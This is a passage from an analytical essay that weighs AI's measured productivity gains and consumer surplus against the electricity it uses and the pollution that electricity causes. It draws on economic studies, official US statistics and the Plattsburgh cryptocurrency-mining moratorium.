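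A time saving is also easy to confuse with the larger productivity gain it produces. If AI cuts the time for a task by 25%, output per hour rises by 33%. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) projects from experiments that AI will raise output per hour by 175.1% in consulting, data analysis and management, and enters that number where Acemoglu enters a cost saving. The result is a 19.9% gain in TFP over ten years. But a 175.1% rise in output per hour is a time saving of only 64%, and using that figure would reduce the result to 7.2%. The calculation also assumes that AI is profitable to use for every task it could do. Acemoglu puts the profitable share of those tasks at 23%, which would reduce the gain further, to 1.7%.

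### Experiments at work

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a review of AI's effect on single tasks. Productivity usually rose by 20% to 60% in controlled studies and by 15% to 30% in most workplace experiments. The economist Alex Imas describes many of the individual studies. In most of them, researchers chose at random who could use AI and compared the results.

Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* includes a 2026 trial, one of the newest it covers, in which Cruces and colleagues gave 1,174 Argentine adults a business problem to solve. Without AI, people with more education scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than people with less (a standard deviation measures how widely scores vary). With AI, both groups scored higher and the gap shrank to 0.14.

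In 2025 Becker and colleagues at the research group METR studied 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. The sample was small and the tools date from early 2025, so the slowdown is poor evidence about today's AI agents. The programmers' misjudgement matters more, because surveys of hours saved depend on workers' own estimates.

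Larger workplace studies have found gains. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents as a software company gave them an AI assistant at different times. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 15%, and by 30% to 35% for the least experienced agents, while the most skilled gained little and sometimes gave slightly worse answers. Cui and colleagues combined three trials with nearly 5,000 programmers and found that those using AI completed 26% more code changes, but their code more often failed to build into working software.

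In the best-known early experiment, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 graduates writing tasks from their own occupations. Wells (2026) reports in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* that access to ChatGPT cut the average time by 40% and raised quality by 18%. But in a 2023 trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI made results worse by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond its abilities.

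Few studies measure AI's effect on a whole business. In a study of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, Otis and colleagues gave some of them an AI adviser for five months and found no average effect on revenue or profit. Businesses that were already doing well improved by about 15%, while weak ones did 8% to 10% worse.

Gains on tasks may not add up to gains for the economy. A programmer who writes code twice as fast must still wait for colleagues to review it, and if coding takes 30% of her week, halving that time saves only 15% of the week. Trial participants also often receive training that ordinary workers do not. Some gains come at a rival's expense. In seven experiments by Fang and colleagues, customer-service chatbots raised online sales by 16%, but some of those sales probably came from other shops, as with the two insurers and their AI sales tool.

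### Hours saved

Surveys avoid the problem of narrow tasks by asking workers about all their work. In 2024 Bick, Blandin and Deming surveyed a representative sample of working-age Americans and found that 23% of workers had used generative AI for work in the previous week. Users estimated that it saved them 5% to 6% of their work hours. Averaged across all workers, including those who did not use AI, the estimated saving was 1.4% of hours, or just under seven minutes in an eight-hour day.

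According to Imas, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis used such self-reports to estimate that generative AI might have raised labour productivity by up to 1.1% to 1.3% since late 2022. This is an upper limit because people can badly misjudge their own speed, as the METR programmers did. Workers may also spend the saved time resting, which would benefit them but not appear in output.

Danish records suggest that the time workers save by using AI has had little effect on employers or pay. Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations to official data on their earnings and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, many of the workers used chatbots, but they could rule out an average effect larger than 2% on earnings or hours. About 8% of users said AI had given them new tasks, such as checking its output.

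### What firms report

Company executives report small gains from AI. In a survey published in March 2026, Baslandze and colleagues asked nearly 750 American executives about its effects. Their answers implied that AI raised output per worker in 2025 by about 0.8% in finance and high-skill services and 0.4% in low-skill services, manufacturing and construction. They expected the gains to roughly double in 2026. They also believed AI had helped more than their own revenue figures implied.

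A larger survey by Yotzov and colleagues covered nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but 89% reported no effect on productivity, according to Wells. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4%, using data from over 12,000 European firms between 2019 and 2024. Better-run firms may be more likely to adopt AI, so the researchers predicted each firm's adoption from that of similar American firms. The gains were larger at firms that also spent more on training staff. Much of the study period was before ChatGPT's release, so the estimate partly reflects older kinds of AI.

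Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, by Baily, Byrne and colleagues, reports 17% in a representative US Census Bureau survey from March 2026 and 88% in a McKinsey survey from November 2025. McKinsey's sample contains many more large corporations. Most American firms are small, and an average across all firms would hide big gains at a few.

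### Why forecasts differ tenfold

Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by 0.66% over ten years. He then lowered this to less than 0.55%, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula and got 6.8%. In September 2026, Korinek, Jones and colleagues used a similar approach for three scenarios up to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute.

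| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek: modest | Korinek: substantial | Korinek: extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks AI could do | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks where AI pays or is in use | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labour's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Gain in TFP | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |

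Korinek and colleagues measure the saving as a fall in the logarithm of cost. Their three values correspond to cost reductions of 26%, 36% and 55%.

Acemoglu's first input, the 20%, looks the most outdated because it is based on what language models could do before they could work as agents. Wells cites an Anthropic study from March 2026 which estimated that AI could already do 75% of a computer programmer's tasks and 67% of a data-entry worker's. These occupations are among the most exposed, so the share of tasks AI could do across the whole economy is lower, but 20% is now hard to defend as a limit for the next decade. The 23% also looks low. Baily and colleagues report that half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, though only 13% used it daily.

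The 27% saving is better supported, since it lies within the usual range for workplace experiments. Replacing only the first two inputs with Aghion and Bunel's values would raise Acemoglu's result to 4.3%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how widely firms will use AI rather than how much it helps them.

Workers surveyed by Bick and colleagues reported that AI saved them 1.4% of their hours. If that figure is right and they used all of the saved time productively, multiplying it by Acemoglu's labour share gives a TFP gain of 0.75%. By the end of 2024, the economy would already have passed his ten-year forecast. His forecast could still hold if the workers overestimated their savings or spent much of that time on leisure.

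GDP would rise by more than TFP, partly because higher productivity encourages investment. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that GDP in 2030 would be 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher in the three Korinek scenarios than without AI. In the extreme scenario, unemployment would be nearly 12%. Even in that scenario, the extra growth would average under 5% a year over six years, so total growth would still be below Nadella's 10% benchmark.

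### The official figures for 2025 and 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) put TFP growth in American private business, excluding farms, at 0.8% in 2025, down from 1.5% in 2024. Labour productivity, output per hour, grew by 2.2%, down from 3.0%. More equipment and software per worker contributed 0.9 of the 2.2 percentage points, and a more experienced and educated workforce contributed 0.4. AI use was rising rapidly while growth in both measures slowed.

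The quarterly figures for labour productivity fluctuate a great deal, and the bureau often revises them by a point or more.

| Period | First estimate, annual rate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | 4.9% |

The revisions for the first two periods appear in Ferreira (2026), in *US Labor Productivity Growth Slows to 1.8% in Q4 2025*, and in Quartz (2026). The third is in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The 4.9% growth was the fastest since 2020, but productivity rose a more typical 2.4% over the year to the third quarter. It has grown 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019 and an average of 2.2% since 1947.

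The same release shows that workers received 52.7% of output as pay, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The release does not attribute the decline to AI. But Nadella told Döpfner that the public would want growth to spread broadly, and a rise in productivity that goes mainly to profits would not meet that condition.

### Whether the figures show an AI effect

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* that AI's effect had become visible. According to new data, employers had added about 403,000 fewer jobs in 2025 than statisticians had thought, while output held up. He calculated that productivity grew by about 2.7% that year, nearly twice the previous decade's average. In March the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised hours worked downwards for six quarters and left output unchanged, which raised its productivity figures too.

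Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who had been sceptical, came to accept that AI might be contributing to productivity. Productivity was 2.2% above the level the Congressional Budget Office had forecast before the pandemic, and studies of individual businesses also suggested that AI was contributing.

Later data have weakened Brynjolfsson's case. According to Ferreira, the bureau cut its estimate of output growth for late 2025, and its figure for full-year productivity growth fell to 2.1%. Furman has made only modest claims since. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that in July 2026 he estimated that AI might have added about 0.5 percentage points in total since 2019. By November, Furman (2026) described the signs of AI in productivity as "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*.

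*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues instead that output per hour rose without any new technology, because firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and then let the number decline. Growth in hours worked slowed most after 2022 in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers. None of six measures of an industry's exposure to AI predicted where hours growth slowed most or where productivity accelerated. During the internet boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output itself accelerated, to about 5% a year.

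This evidence is strong for the years it covers, but the industry data end in 2024, before AI agents were in wide use. CSIS also cites a measure of TFP that removes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder. It grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, so it misses the strong third quarter. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, finds that AI's effect on productivity appears small so far and that most of the recent pickup began before generative AI spread. The economists still think large and lasting effects are likely.

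The dispute is hard to settle because any effect is small compared with the errors in the data. The March revisions, together with new figures for the end of 2025, raised estimated growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. The increase adds up to roughly 1% over six years, about twice what Furman thinks AI has contributed in total.

### The productivity J-curve

When a firm adopts a new general-purpose technology, its measured productivity can fall before it rises. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call this the productivity J-curve.

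Suppose a firm with 100 employees produces $20 million a year. It assigns ten of them to reorganise its work around AI for a year, and output falls to $18 million, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The reorganisation has lasting value, as a new machine would, but statisticians count the machine as output and mostly do not count the reorganisation. If output later rises to $23 million with the same staff, measured productivity has grown by 28% from its low point. Some of that growth is the return on the uncounted work, so the early figures understate productivity growth and the later ones overstate it.

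The uncounted investment can be very large. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that counting such investment in computer hardware and software would raise the level of American TFP by 15.9%. According to Wells, Brynjolfsson expects firms to spend $9 or $10 on it for every dollar they spend on physical technology and software. Furman says $840 billion a year is going into data centres and their equipment, so this ratio would imply $7.6 trillion or more in uncounted investment each year, over a fifth of American GDP. That is implausible for a single year, so the ratio can at best describe spending over a long period.

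Weak productivity figures in 2025 would be consistent both with AI transforming the economy later and with AI being of little use. The gains from computers were slow to appear. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and productivity then grew by only about 1.5% a year until a boom began in 1995. If Nadella's five-year test had been applied to computers in 1987, they would have failed it in 1992, three years before the boom.

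The J-curve can also be an excuse, since a defender of any disappointing technology can claim that the gains are still to come. The argument is more convincing when some firms have already passed the low point. Furman told Yicai that perhaps 10% of firms had worked out how to use AI and gained a lot, while others had become less productive because they had hired people to experiment with it. Ma (2026) reports in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that Brynjolfsson thinks the whole economy is moving into what he calls the "harvest phase". If he is right, the executives who expected their gains to double in 2026 should report that they did.

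### Why building data centres raises GDP

Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it, because GDP counts investment as well as consumption. But GDP also subtracts imports. If a company spends $1 billion on a data centre, with $750 million going on imported computers and $250 million on American construction work and equipment, US GDP rises by only $250 million that year.

Claims that AI is driving American growth often leave out imports. Wells reports that AI investment accounted for nearly 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. Assuming that 75% of this extra investment goes on imports, Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to simulate its effect and found that it raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The total rises to 0.6% if it includes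 the boom in technology shares, which makes people feel richer and spend more. Neither figure includes any productivity gain from using AI.

Even this gain comes partly at the expense of other investment. The economy was already near full employment, so the extra demand pushed up interest rates and discouraged borrowers such as housebuilders. Carollo and colleagues find that data centres' demand for parts such as memory chips, along with more expensive software, has raised overall inflation. A household may therefore pay more for a laptop before it benefits from the data centres.

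Construction spending is a poor measure of the benefit that Nadella's argument requires. Companies spend the money because they expect AI to be valuable, but they could be wrong. Some of the spending also raises labour productivity, which measures output per hour without deducting the cost of the machines. Total factor productivity (TFP) does deduct that cost, so it is the better statistic for his test.

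### Health, education and public services

At Davos, Nadella named health, education and public administration among the areas where AI had to change outcomes. Productivity statistics can miss such changes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves government and non-profit institutions out of its business productivity figures, so better teaching in state schools or quicker diagnosis in non-profit hospitals would barely affect those figures. In GDP, American statisticians value most government services at what they cost to provide, so a tax office that handled the same number of cases with half the staff would appear to produce less.

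In these fields, measuring AI's benefit means choosing an outcome and comparing people who had AI with people who did not. In the best example, the MASAI breast-screening trial, Gommers and colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with AI support or to the usual system, in which two radiologists read each scan. According to Imas's summary, AI cut the number of readings by 44%, from 109,692 to 61,248, and raised the number of cancers found at screening from 262 to 338. The rate of false alarms did not change.

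Finding more cancers does not necessarily improve health, because some would never have caused harm. A better indicator is the number of cancers that appear between screenings, which the scans may have missed. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI saves radiologists' time without making screening worse, but weaker evidence that it improves women's health. The system was a specialised program for reading scans, not one of the large general models behind much of the new demand for electricity.

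In education, the outcome that matters is what students can do later without AI. Shen and Tamkin had 52 software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming tool, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a test afterwards, the AI group scored 50% and the others 67%. AI did not save a significant amount of time. The people who used AI mainly to explain ideas scored much better than those who let it do the work. In the Argentine trial, most of the advantage that AI had given less-educated people also disappeared when they worked without it. Both studies tested adults on short exercises, so the results may not apply to a school that designs its lessons around AI. But they show that students' work during a course could improve while their learning got worse.

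In public administration, the simplest measures are waiting times, errors and the cost per case. A government could collect them by adapting the method used in the study of customer-support agents. A benefits office, for example, could introduce an AI assistant to one team at a time and count the cases each team resolves per hour. It would also need to check the decisions, because an office that worked faster but wrongly refused more claims would be saving money at the claimants' expense. Nadella's examples, quicker mortgage decisions and less paperwork when patients leave hospital, could be tested in the same way.

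## Comparing the benefit with the electricity used

The gain to users is the only benefit of AI that economists have measured as a yearly dollar total for the whole United States. Dividing it by the electricity AI uses gives a benefit per kWh, which can be compared with the damage each kWh does. The figures come from different dates, and several costs and benefits have no estimate.

| Item, United States | Amount per year | Date |
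|---|---|---|
| Consumer surplus from generative AI | $172 billion | March 2026 |
| Employers' and AI companies' gains | No reliable total | |
| Electricity used by AI | 38 TWh | Data centres running in the third quarter of 2025 |
| Pollution and climate damage from that electricity | $3.7 billion | 2025 |
| Higher bills and a less reliable grid | No national total for AI | |

The $172 billion comes from the survey in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues offered users money to give up AI for a month. The other two figures come from Muller, who assigned AI 15% of data centres' electricity use and 15% of the $24.6 billion of damage that electricity causes. The damage is about 10 cents per kWh.

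Dividing $172 billion by 38 TWh gives a consumer surplus of about $4.50 per kWh, roughly 45 times the damage. The surplus remains far larger than the damage under Muller's alternative assumptions. The damage falls to 4 cents per kWh with his lower carbon price and rises to 12 cents if fine particles are deadlier than he assumes in his main estimate.

A harsher test replaces the average value of AI to a user, $124.50 a month, with the median, $11.48. This cuts the total surplus to $16 billion and the surplus per kWh to about 40 cents, which is still four times the damage. The median leaves out most of what heavy users gain, so the estimate is too low, but it guards against a minority of users having exaggerated the value they get.

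### How much electricity American AI uses

The 38 TWh is the least reliable number in the calculation. Muller credits the 15% share to the IEA, but it comes from *Data Centre Energy Use*, a review by two independent researchers, Kamiya and Coroamă (2025), which includes a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the IEA's views. They finished it in March 2025, so it does not cover a year in which, according to the IEA, electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew by 50%.

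Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) more recently estimated that AI-focused sites used 155 of the 485 TWh that data centres consumed worldwide in 2025, or 32%, and probably about 2% of American electricity. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* puts American demand that year at 4,051 TWh, so 2% is about 81 TWh, more than twice Muller's figure.

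The surplus figure dates from 2026, when AI was using even more electricity. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimated in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that American data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, based on shipments of computer equipment. They expected growth of 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, which would bring the 2026 total to about 302 TWh. They do not give AI's share for 2026, but Gartner (2026) forecast that AI servers would use 47% of all server electricity worldwide that year. Applying that share to the American total gives about 143 TWh. This is rough, because AI sites need less cooling than older data centres, and AI probably uses a larger share of server electricity in the United States than worldwide.

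| Estimate of US AI electricity | TWh | Surplus per kWh, using the mean | Surplus per kWh, using the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muller's 15% share, 2025 | 38 | $4.50 | 42 cents |
| 2% of American electricity, 2025 | 81 | $2.10 | 20 cents |
| Smith and colleagues' total with Gartner's share, 2026 | 143 | $1.20 | 11 cents |

One estimate supports Muller. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by EPRI and the research group Epoch AI, put American AI capacity at around 5 gigawatts, according to Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*. Running continuously, that capacity would use 44 TWh a year. But that would be less than 30% of the world's AI electricity, which seems too low for the country where most leading AI companies are based.

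The electricity figure for 2025 also has an upper limit. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other equipment, or 263 TWh a year at full power. Even if Americans had used all of them, the surplus would still be 65 cents per kWh.

The surplus based on the mean is at least several times the damage whichever estimate is right, but the surplus based on the median is barely larger than the damage in 2026. The median result overstates the problem because it compares the typical user's benefit with everybody's electricity use. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot takes about 0.6 watt-hours (Wh, a thousandth of a kWh), including a share of the energy spent developing the model. Someone who sends 20 such messages a day uses 0.36 kWh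 a month, which causes less than 4 cents of damage.

If all 115 million American users did the same, they would use about half a TWh a year, under 2% of even Muller's total. The rest of the electricity goes to agents, video, business software, research on new models and customers abroad. The survey covers only part of the value of those uses, so $4.50 is too low for ordinary chatbot use and may be too high or too low for AI as a whole.

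### Muller's comparison with GDP

Muller compared AI's $3.7 billion of damage with its possible gains in output instead of consumer surplus. If AI raised American GDP by 0.5%, or roughly $150 billion, the damage would be 2.4% of the gain. It would be about 1% of the gain if AI raised GDP by 1%, and about 12% if AI raised GDP by 0.1%.

The 0.5% is an assumption. Muller did not estimate AI's effect on GDP, and he calls these calculations provisional. By these calculations, AI would need to raise GDP by only about 0.012% to offset $3.7 billion of damage, or by about 0.05% to offset the $14 billion of damage under the 143 TWh estimate.

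Official statistics cannot detect an effect of that size, since ordinary revisions to the productivity figures are many times larger. Nadella's demand that AI show up in "real stats" is therefore far stricter than requiring its benefits to exceed the harm from its power stations' pollution, and AI could fail his test for years while meeting the weaker one.

### Chips and buildings cost more than power

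AI's benefits can easily justify its electricity use even if AI is a bad investment. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* puts the cost of an advanced AI data centre, including its computers, at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt of capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives about $30,000. Smith and colleagues assume that AI servers last five years on average.

At $40,000 per kilowatt, and with Muller's assumption that data centres run at 55% of capacity, the investment costs about $1.66 for every kWh used over five years. This excludes interest and the value of the building after the chips wear out. The average business price of electricity is about 13 cents per kWh and the pollution damage about 10 cents, so together they make up roughly an eighth of the full cost of $1.89.

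Suppose an AI service is worth 60 cents per kWh to its users. That is more than twice the cost of its power and pollution, but $1.29 per kWh less than its full cost. The company should therefore keep running the service on chips it already owns, but not build another data centre for it.

Investors bear most of such a loss, and they chose the risk, so the data centre's neighbours have no grievance over it. The loss still reduces social surplus. Some of the $172 billion may also be a transfer from investors to users, if AI companies charge less than the service costs to provide. The IEA reports that investors grew more cautious in late 2025 because of this spending, which leading companies planned to raise to $715 billion in 2026.

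Because the investment in AI is so large, charging companies 10 cents per kWh for their pollution would raise the cost of AI computing by only about 6%. The charge would compensate for the damage but do little to reduce AI's electricity use.

### The next data centre

A town deciding on a data centre needs to know what it would add, and the average for existing ones can be a poor guide. Between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, consumer surplus rose from $116 billion to $172 billion. If we apply Gartner's shares to Smith and colleagues' totals for both years, AI's electricity use rose by about 66 TWh, from 77 to 143. The extra surplus comes to about 85 cents per extra kWh, compared with an average of $1.50 in 2025.

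This estimate is crude. The 2025 surplus figure is doubtful, and using the later count of users for that year lowers the result to 60 cents. Some of the new electricity also went into models that people had not yet used. But the direction of the result makes sense, since people probably adopted the most valuable uses first.

A 100-megawatt data centre running at 55% of capacity uses about 0.48 TWh of electricity a year and causes about $47 million of damage. It would add $1 billion of surplus at the average surplus per kWh across 81 TWh, or about $410 million at a surplus of 85 cents per kWh. If it made only videos that viewers liked no better than what they would otherwise have watched, it would add almost no surplus.

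The differences between uses of AI are larger than any of these adjustments. Our World in Data gives about 0.3 Wh for a typical text query and 50 Wh for an agent task that involves reasoning. Generating a video might use as much electricity as a step in a search for new drugs, but a survey of today's users could record only the video's value.

The electricity an extra request uses also depends on the time of day. Companies install enough servers for their busiest hours, and Smith and colleagues expect the servers that answer users' requests to run at only 20% of their computing capacity by 2030. An idle server still draws about 20% of its maximum power. If a busy one draws the maximum, a server that is busy 20% of the time uses over 40% of its electricity while idle. An extra request at a quiet hour therefore adds less electricity use than the average request, while one at the peak may require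 another server.

### Training, and energy saved elsewhere

Training a model takes electricity once, which can be averaged over all its later uses. Our World in Data cites an estimate of 0.31 TWh for training Grok 4, a model xAI released in July 2025. If people asked it a billion questions, training would add 310 Wh to each, about a thousand times what a simple answer takes. With a trillion questions, it would add only 0.31 Wh to each.

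The final training run is also a small part of development. Ostrovsky reports that it accounted for less than a quarter of the computing that OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai used for research and development. The rest went to experiments and to models that the companies never released.

Smith and colleagues estimate that training used about 35% of AI servers' power in 2024 and expect this share to fall to about 20% by 2030. A substantial part of the electricity counted in any year therefore produces benefits in later years, which makes the surplus per kWh look too low in a fast-growing industry. Counting the later benefits corrects this only if people go on to use the models. When several companies train similar models and most users choose one of them, the electricity spent on the others brings little benefit.

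AI may also change how much energy everyone else uses. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 3% of the world's final energy consumption by 2035 if companies overcome the barriers to adopting them. It estimates that faster growth caused by AI could raise energy demand by 1% to 4% that year, which could cancel the saving. Ostrovsky adds that much of the potential saving comes from older kinds of machine learning, not from the language models that are driving up electricity use.

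### Where the benefit and the damage fall

Chatbot users live all over the country, and people who live near a data centre benefit no more from chatbots' answers than other users do. They may, however, earn income from the industry, so Muller also compared the damage with earnings from data processing in each state. In North Dakota the damage is $665 million, 15 times the earnings of $44 million. The damage also exceeds earnings in Wyoming, Iowa, Nebraska, Oklahoma and New Mexico.

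These ratios exaggerate the local loss because they include climate damage. In Virginia, data centres cause $869 million of local air pollution damage a year, less than a fifth of the $4.8 billion that people there earn from the industry. In Iowa, the damage is $391 million, about two-thirds of the $581 million that people earn. Muller finds the highest air pollution damage in big cities such as Houston, Dallas and Chicago, where more people breathe the air.

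His method uses grid averages, so it misses power plants that companies build on site. Ostrovsky describes one in Memphis, where xAI installed gas turbines to supply the data centre that trained Grok 4. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, then spiked in nearby neighbourhoods. A national surplus of several dollars per kWh does not address the pollution that people living there face.

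### Tokens, intelligence and value added

AI companies and researchers use other yardsticks to relate AI to its power use, and most of them measure output.

| Yardstick | What it counts | Output or benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per dollar per watt | Tokens produced | Output |
| Intelligence per watt | Tasks done correctly | Output, adjusted for quality |
| Value added per kWh | Wages, profits and some taxes | Output at market prices |
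| Consumer surplus per kWh | Users' gains | Benefit to users only |
| Social surplus per kWh | Everyone's gains minus external costs | Benefit, but nobody has measured it for AI |

At Davos, Nadella said that tokens per dollar per watt had to keep improving, according to heise online's *Microsoft CEO Nadella*. This is a sensible engineering target, but it counts a token in a spam email the same as a token in a diagnosis. Many tokens also never reach a person. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026) describes a user whose coding agent used 3.2 billion tokens in eight weeks. The agent rereads its working memory at every step, and only about 0.4% of the tokens were text that the user saw. If the developers found a way to avoid the rereading, the token count would fall sharply and the user would be just as well off.

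*Intelligence per Watt* (2025) uses a more helpful measure, dividing a model's accuracy on a set of tasks by the power it draws. The study covers models that run on people's own computers and reports a 5.3-fold improvement between 2023 and 2025. This could matter for social permission, since a query answered on a laptop needs no data centre. But the measure leaves out how long a model takes to answer, so it doesn't show the total energy used. If a laptop is as accurate as a server, draws a tenth of the power and takes twenty times as long, it scores ten times better but uses twice the energy. Accuracy is also an incomplete measure of benefit, because a correct answer is useful only if someone needed it.

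*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) takes a theoretical approach related to this measure. It starts from the minimum energy that physics requires for computation and derives limits on how much intelligence a system can produce with a given amount of power. It does not distinguish valuable uses from worthless ones.

Of these yardsticks, only value added per kWh allows comparison with other industries. By Muller's figures, the data-processing industry's output was $544 billion in 2024, or about $2.20 for each kWh that data centres used in 2025. American manufacturing produces about $3 trillion a year. Ostrovsky puts the whole industrial sector's electricity use at an average of 120 gigawatts, or about 1,050 TWh a year, so manufacturing adds nearly $3 per kWh. The economy as a whole adds more than $7 per kWh.

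The comparison understates the value data centres produce per kWh, partly because their electricity total includes cryptocurrency mines and partly because much of the value of computing is counted in the output of the firms that use it. Figures for single states are even more misleading. Data processing adds 30 cents of value per kWh in Virginia and 2 cents in North Dakota, mainly because companies record their output where their offices are.

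Value added per kWh can also mislead a government that is deciding how to allocate electricity. A law firm adds far more value per kWh than an aluminium smelter, but it already has all the electricity it wants, so another megawatt would not increase the value it adds.

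## Technologies that lost public acceptance, and some that kept it

Nadella said history shows the need for social permission, but he named no examples. The most likely candidates are Bitcoin mining, supersonic airliners, nuclear power and genetically modified food, because each lost public acceptance in some countries. Air conditioning, by contrast, uses far more electricity than AI, yet almost nobody has asked its owners to justify it.

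The five cases test whether people who stop tolerating a technology can stop it (premise 2 of his argument), whether people want a benefit in return for tolerating one (premise 3), and whether countries must be able to measure that benefit (premise 4).

### Bitcoin mining in Plattsburgh

Bitcoin mining is the closest parallel to AI. Like an AI data center, a mine is a building full of computers that uses a great deal of electricity, employs few people and can be built wherever power is cheap.

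Bitcoin is a digital currency that no bank runs. Miners around the world compete to add each batch of transactions to a shared record by having computers guess numbers until one solves a puzzle, and the winner receives new coins. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026), the network adjusts the puzzle so that a new batch appears about every ten minutes, however many computers are guessing. Doubling the electricity therefore does not double the coins. The extra electricity makes the record harder to falsify, but otherwise the miners resemble the two insurers with AI sales tools, each spending money to win what a rival would have won.

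Plattsburgh, a city of almost 20,000 people in upstate New York, has a quota of cheap hydroelectric power. By early 2018, two cryptocurrency mining companies there employed only a few people but used more electricity than the local paper plant, according to the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Plattsburgh halts cryptocurrency mining* (2018). They pushed the city over its quota, so it had to buy more expensive power elsewhere. State regulators blamed the two companies for a rise of about $10 in the average household's bill that January, according to Utility Dive.

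In March 2018 the city council stopped considering new mines for 18 months. Los Angeles Times' *Bitcoin mining banned by New York town upset over soaring electricity bills* (2018) quotes the law's aim of protecting the city's "natural, historic, cultural and electrical resources". The council, elected by the people paying the higher bills, could act quickly because the city owns its electricity utility and controls land use.

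The moratorium did not apply to existing mines. One of them, Coinmint, kept operating and later fought a $1 million electricity charge, according to Electricity Forum's *Cryptocurrency firm in Plattsburgh fights $1 million electric charge*. The council voted six to one to end the moratorium after less than a year. WAMC's *Plattsburgh lifts cryptocurrency moratorium* (2019) reports that the councillor who proposed ending it did not expect an influx of new mines. The price of Bitcoin had fallen by more than half in the meantime, so new mines were less of a concern.

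In March 2018, New York's regulators had also begun letting municipal utilities charge more to customers that use a lot of power in a small space and do not qualify for economic development assistance. Fortune's *Bitcoin miners can now be charged extra for electricity* (2018) reports their reasoning that mines made up as much as a third of some utilities' demand "without commensurate local economic benefits". In the village of Akron, one company's request for 5 megawatts would have raised the annual cost of the village's bulk power by 54%. The new rate made miners pay more of the costs they caused, and the exemption for businesses that qualified for assistance made local benefit a reason to charge less.

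Plattsburgh has since extended this approach to AI in two proposed laws. City of Plattsburgh's *Local Law P-1 of 2026* (2026), proposed in May, would require mines and data centres to employ at least 12 people on site if they use between 1 and 2 megawatts, and at least 18 if they use more. The minimum would be the same for a data centre of 100 megawatts as for one just over 2 megawatts, so the rule would be strictest on small facilities. It also treats jobs as a benefit, although they count as a cost in social surplus. In August the mayor proposed a 12-month moratorium on new mines, AI computing facilities and other data centres of 300 kilowatts or more (City of Plattsburgh, *Local Law P-2 of 2026*, 2026). The council scheduled a hearing and vote on such a moratorium for 15 October (Bradley, *Plattsburgh Common Council considering temporary moratorium on “certain high energy use facilities”*,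 2026).

Both proposals would treat a data center that mines Bitcoin the same as one that answers medical questions. AI may be much more useful to the world than mining, but the two kinds of data center will look similar to a council that considers electricity use and local jobs.

### What mining cost, and what the coins were worth

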